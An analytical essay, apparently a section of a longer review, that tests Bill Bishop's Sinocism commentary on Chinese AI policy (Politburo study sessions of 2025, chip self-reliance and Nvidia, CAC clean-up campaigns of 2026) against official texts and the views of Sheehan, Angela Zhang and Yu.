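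A general AI law would outrank all these rules because the national legislature would pass it. Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) reports that the State Council listed a draft AI law among its legislative priorities on 31 May 2023, after the CAC adopted the Interim Measures but before they were published. By August, specialists were debating a text proposed by experts, not the government, in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023).

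More than three years later, there is no sign that the legislature has passed such a law. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) said that China "intends to accelerate legislation" on AI governance, which could equally mean several narrower laws. In August, Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) named no general AI law among the bills before the legislature's standing committee, although the draft revision of the traffic law had a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) also named none among the laws adopted on 6 November. Lawmakers did ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that day.

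## How Sinocism connects AI to Party control and technology policy

The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025 and another on internet governance that November. In his Sinocism issues on these sessions, Bishop tried to work out what the leadership wants from AI, whereas his 2023 comments had been about one regulator's draft.

### The April session and Nvidia

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first session on AI since 2018. The next day Sinocism published the full readout in Chinese and English, preceded by a few highlights from Bishop. He called the meeting more bad news in China for Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, and more good news for Huawei, its Chinese rival.

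Bishop's evidence is one sentence. In *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Xi calls for concentrated work on "high-end microchips and foundational software" and for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, Webster explains that the Chinese term means free of troublesome foreign dependencies. Bishop's "independent, controllable" is closer to that meaning than "autonomously controllable", which might suggest machines that control themselves.

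If the state helps Chinese companies make chips so that the country can do without foreign ones, Chinese buyers will need fewer from Nvidia. Triolo told DigiChina that the sentence was a direct response to what the leaders probably see as an existential threat from falling behind in AI. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* also took it as a call for independence from foreign suppliers. Bishop's remark about Huawei is a reasonable guess about who would benefit, but the readout names no company and sets no date.

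Bishop went further when he called the meeting more evidence that the United States and China had reached "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, no matter how much Washington relaxes its export controls. China can want both its own chips and shared standards, but the readout is poor evidence of a final split because Xi ends it by asking countries to bring their governance rules and technical standards closer together. Bishop thought the request was a smart response to a draft American rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power, while Toner connected it with America's retreat from international leadership.

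Later evidence supports Bishop more on China's move away from Nvidia than on how far that move will go. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. Yet imported chips still dominate what Yu calls the "upper stack", and Yu expects a mixture of foreign and domestic hardware for now. In his issue of 1 December 2025, Bishop quoted a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies can use Nvidia chips that they can't buy at home. Such training had increased since April, when Washington added to Nvidia's bad news by moving to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China.

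Bishop's highlights left out the paragraph most relevant to regulation, in which Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and told officials to speed up work on laws, standards and ethical guidelines. He also wanted systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told DigiChina that this was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", but they were unsure whether the warning would bring rules sooner. Toner was struck mainly by how little the message had changed since 2018.

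A year later, in May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Sinocism posted an English version of the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), which the AI model Claude translated and the newsletter edited. When asked about the policy's background, the CAC's official cited the same paragraph of Xi's words on laws and monitoring. The official also mentioned a State Council target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. Bishop had noticed the push for adoption in April 2025, when he wrote that Xi wanted AI to spread through the economy and society much faster.

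### The November session and social control

The November session was about the "internet ecosystem", the official phrase for online content and the businesses behind it. Bishop saw a "marked shift" in the leadership's view of AI, from seeing it as an industry to regulate to seeing it as a "functional instrument of social control and state capacity". The table shows the phrases he relied on alongside CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

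| Bishop's inference | Official wording in CSET's translation | What the wording refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must use AI to understand public opinion | "use the internet to comprehend the will of the people" | The internet, not AI |
| AI should make governance predictive | "more forward-looking, precise, systematic, and collaborative" | Internet governance in general |
| AI is a vital support for the regime | AI and big data bring challenges but also "supporting conditions" | Governing the internet |
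| The CAC and security agencies must speed up AI-driven censorship and surveillance | "establish application scenarios" | New internet technology; no agency or use named |

Bishop was wrong to connect Xi's remark about public opinion to AI. In the Chinese text of *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Xi asks officials to get better at using 网络, the internet, to learn what people think, and he does not mention AI until four paragraphs later. The phrase about forward-looking governance comes from the opening paragraph and is not specifically about AI either. "Vital" is Bishop's own word. State television's English version, CCTV+'s *China-Xi/Cyberspace Governance* (2025), describes AI and big data much more mildly, as presenting challenges while "offering new avenues for support".

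His general point still holds despite these errors. In a note above the translation, CSET also concluded that Xi seems to see AI more as a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet.

It is harder to establish whether this was a shift. The April session was about developing and supervising AI and the November one was about cleaning up the internet, so the emphasis could have changed because the subject did. It would be fairer to compare November with an earlier session on the internet. The practice is also older than Bishop's wording suggests. The legal scholar Angela Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that in April 2018, after ByteDance's news app Toutiao was temporarily pulled from app stores for inappropriate content, the authorities required corrective measures that combined AI with human oversight to bring the content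 into line with socialist values.

The last claim in the table is the most consequential. Bishop hedged it, writing that the phrase "implies a mandate" for the CAC and the security apparatus. The Chinese wording gives his reading some support, because the new technology is for the field of 网信 (internet and information affairs), and the CAC's everyday Chinese name, 网信办, means the office for that field. In a speech about harmful content, "application scenarios" could well include software that finds banned posts. The readout gives much less support for the part about surveillance, and the same phrase would also fit tools for catching online fraud.

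The *Study Times* article that Bishop printed below his analysis better supports the censorship part. In it, Zhao Weidong of Beijing's municipal propaganda department called for "advanced information technology" to screen out harmful material and keep Western cultural "dross" out of the country. But the article appeared on the day of the session, before the readout came out, so it is evidence of what propaganda officials were already thinking rather than of an order from the Politburo.

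Bishop also expected the work to speed up. ASPI's *The Party’s AI* (2025), a study from an Australian security think tank published the same month, describes the Party already using language models to automate censorship and strengthen surveillance. Law's *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) also describes a censorship system now supported by powerful AI. Both studies make Bishop's expectation plausible, but neither shows that the session changed the pace. Showing this would require dated evidence from before and after November 2025, such as tenders for censorship software or the CAC's instructions to platforms on automated review.

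The next morning, Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) cited Bishop but kept little of his caution. It opened with analysts warning that China's AI regulation was turning increasingly toward censorship and surveillance. Bishop had been interpreting a meeting that had not changed any regulation.

### The CAC's campaigns of 2026

Bishop (2026), in *DeepSeek distilling Open AI*, reported on 13 February that the CAC had begun its annual clean-up of the internet before the Spring Festival holiday, and wrote that this time AI was "in the crosshairs". He translated part of the list of targets, which included incoherent articles that AI had mass-produced, violent scenes inserted into classic cartoons, and family quarrels invented to attract traffic. China Daily also reported the campaign against AI "junk information". Other targets had little to do with AI, such as posts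 that discourage marriage and childbearing, and fights between fan clubs, which the authorities were already trying to suppress in 2021.

Bishop added that the CAC had recently penalised tens of thousands of accounts on Weibo, WeChat and Douyin for failing to label AI-generated content. Some had made up stories about a dog that rescued a baby at a train station or defused a bomb. Others had used AI to impersonate celebrities sending New Year's greetings.

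In all these cases the CAC treats AI as something to police, a view that Bishop said in December the leadership was moving beyond. But a regulator can both punish people for unlabelled videos and use AI to find them. With so many accounts, software probably did much of the searching, but Bishop's item gives no evidence of how the CAC found them.

The campaign fits another of Bishop's December predictions better. Xi had called on officials to cut the "interest chains" behind online disorder, and Bishop took this as a sign of a coming crackdown on businesses that mass-produce content and the algorithms that reward it. Several of the February targets are of this kind. But the clean-up takes place every year, so some sort of crackdown would have happened anyway.

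The CAC then turned to the companies that make AI products. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China’s investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) describes an investigation that the CAC announced on 30 April. The first results, on 6 July, involved Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others. According to ORCA's *News in China*, the CAC also brought regulators and large platforms together for a national conference on internet ecosystem governance, which was the subject of the November session. There it stressed the platforms' accountability. None of this is evidence of faster AI-driven censorship, but the lack of evidence here counts only weakly against Bishop, because the authorities have less reason to publicise their censorship tools than their campaigns.

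### Values in the training data

Zhao's article also bears on how AI imbued with socialist values would operate abroad, a question Bishop left open in April 2023. Zhao warned against "algorithm supremacy", in which content follows the algorithm and people end up under its control. To instil Core Socialist Values in models, he proposed "mainstream corpora", large collections of approved text under Chinese control.

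Bishop thought the article gave American companies and regulators reason to be "even more cautious" about Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Zhao was worried about Chinese teenagers who idolise Western culture, and he mentions neither exports nor open-source models in the passages Bishop translated. But Bishop's inference is sound, because a model keeps the values it was trained to have wherever it is run.

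It is unclear how much these collections would affect a model's answers. Zhao wrote that China must "accelerate" building them, so he was describing a goal, not the contents of any existing model. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that the generative AI rules already require developers, in practice, to exclude politically sensitive data from training. Zhao wanted developers to add approved material as well. An American company choosing a model would learn more from testing its answers on political subjects than from reading an article by a Beijing official.

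### Sheehan, Angela Zhang and Yu

Bishop starts with what Xi tells the Politburo, whereas Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) starts with the finished rules and traces their contents backwards. Sheehan agrees with Bishop that the Party's first aim is to make the technology serve its own agenda, above all control of information, but he found that many provisions had other origins. Academics and journalists documented the hardships of food-delivery workers, which led to protections for those workers in the algorithm rules. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes". The CAC wrote the drafts, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries, and then persuaded ministries competing for influence to sign the final versions.

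Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but they had not done so for the AI rules, which also lacked the uncompromising approach typical of his interventions. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the direction and others work out the provisions.

One way to test this is to check where a new rule's contents first appeared. If they came from Xi's speeches, reading the readouts as Bishop does should be a good way to predict regulation. If scholars and ministries had them first, the readouts mostly confirm work already under way. Xi's April paragraph on risk slightly supports Sheehan's view, because Wagner and Zhou found similar monitoring and emergency mechanisms in AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. But the CAC cited Xi when it explained its policy on agents,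 so the idea presumably gained authority once he endorsed it.

Angela Zhang thinks most commentators exaggerate how restrictive the rules are. In her view, Chinese law also works as a signal, and the generative AI rules showed companies, investors and local governments that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. The rules helped to coordinate these groups but gave the public little protection. She points out that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict with them. American export controls and the weak economy of 2023 made the government even less willing to impose strict rules.

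This is close to Bishop's view that the April 2023 draft was probably "quite supportive" of the industry. She also agrees with his later emphasis on control, calling the fear of losing control over public discourse the "major driver" of AI regulation. The two claims are consistent if Beijing is strict about political content and lenient about most other things.

Zhang's claim about weak protection will hold up well if the CAC acts mainly against political speech and seldom against companies that mishandle personal data. She wrote before the labelling rules and the campaigns of 2026, and the investigation into AI applications counts somewhat against her claim because it covers data security as well as harmful content. The balance may also change over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and minimal regulation, and the crackdown on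 technology companies came straight after it.

Yu relies less on policy documents and more on what the state builds, and sums up the approach with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Officials plan the power supply, data centres, chips and training of engineers, and companies then compete. For example, a project begun in 2022 moves computing to western provinces where land and electricity are cheaper. Yu calls the result "managed pluralism", meaning that many companies compete within a system the state has built and governs. In a later article carried by interest.co.nz, Angela Zhang similarly describes a "state-orchestrated platform" on which mostly private companies compete.

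Yu and Bishop agree that Beijing is steering buyers towards Chinese chips, but Yu attributes more initiative to companies. Bishop's account of the November session treats AI as a tool of the Party, while Yu describes companies that consider customers and rivals as well as officials. Which account fits better depends on what companies do when following official policy would cost them money. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models abroad in the months after Xi called for self-reliance in chips, which looks more like the managed competition Yu describes than obedience to a command.
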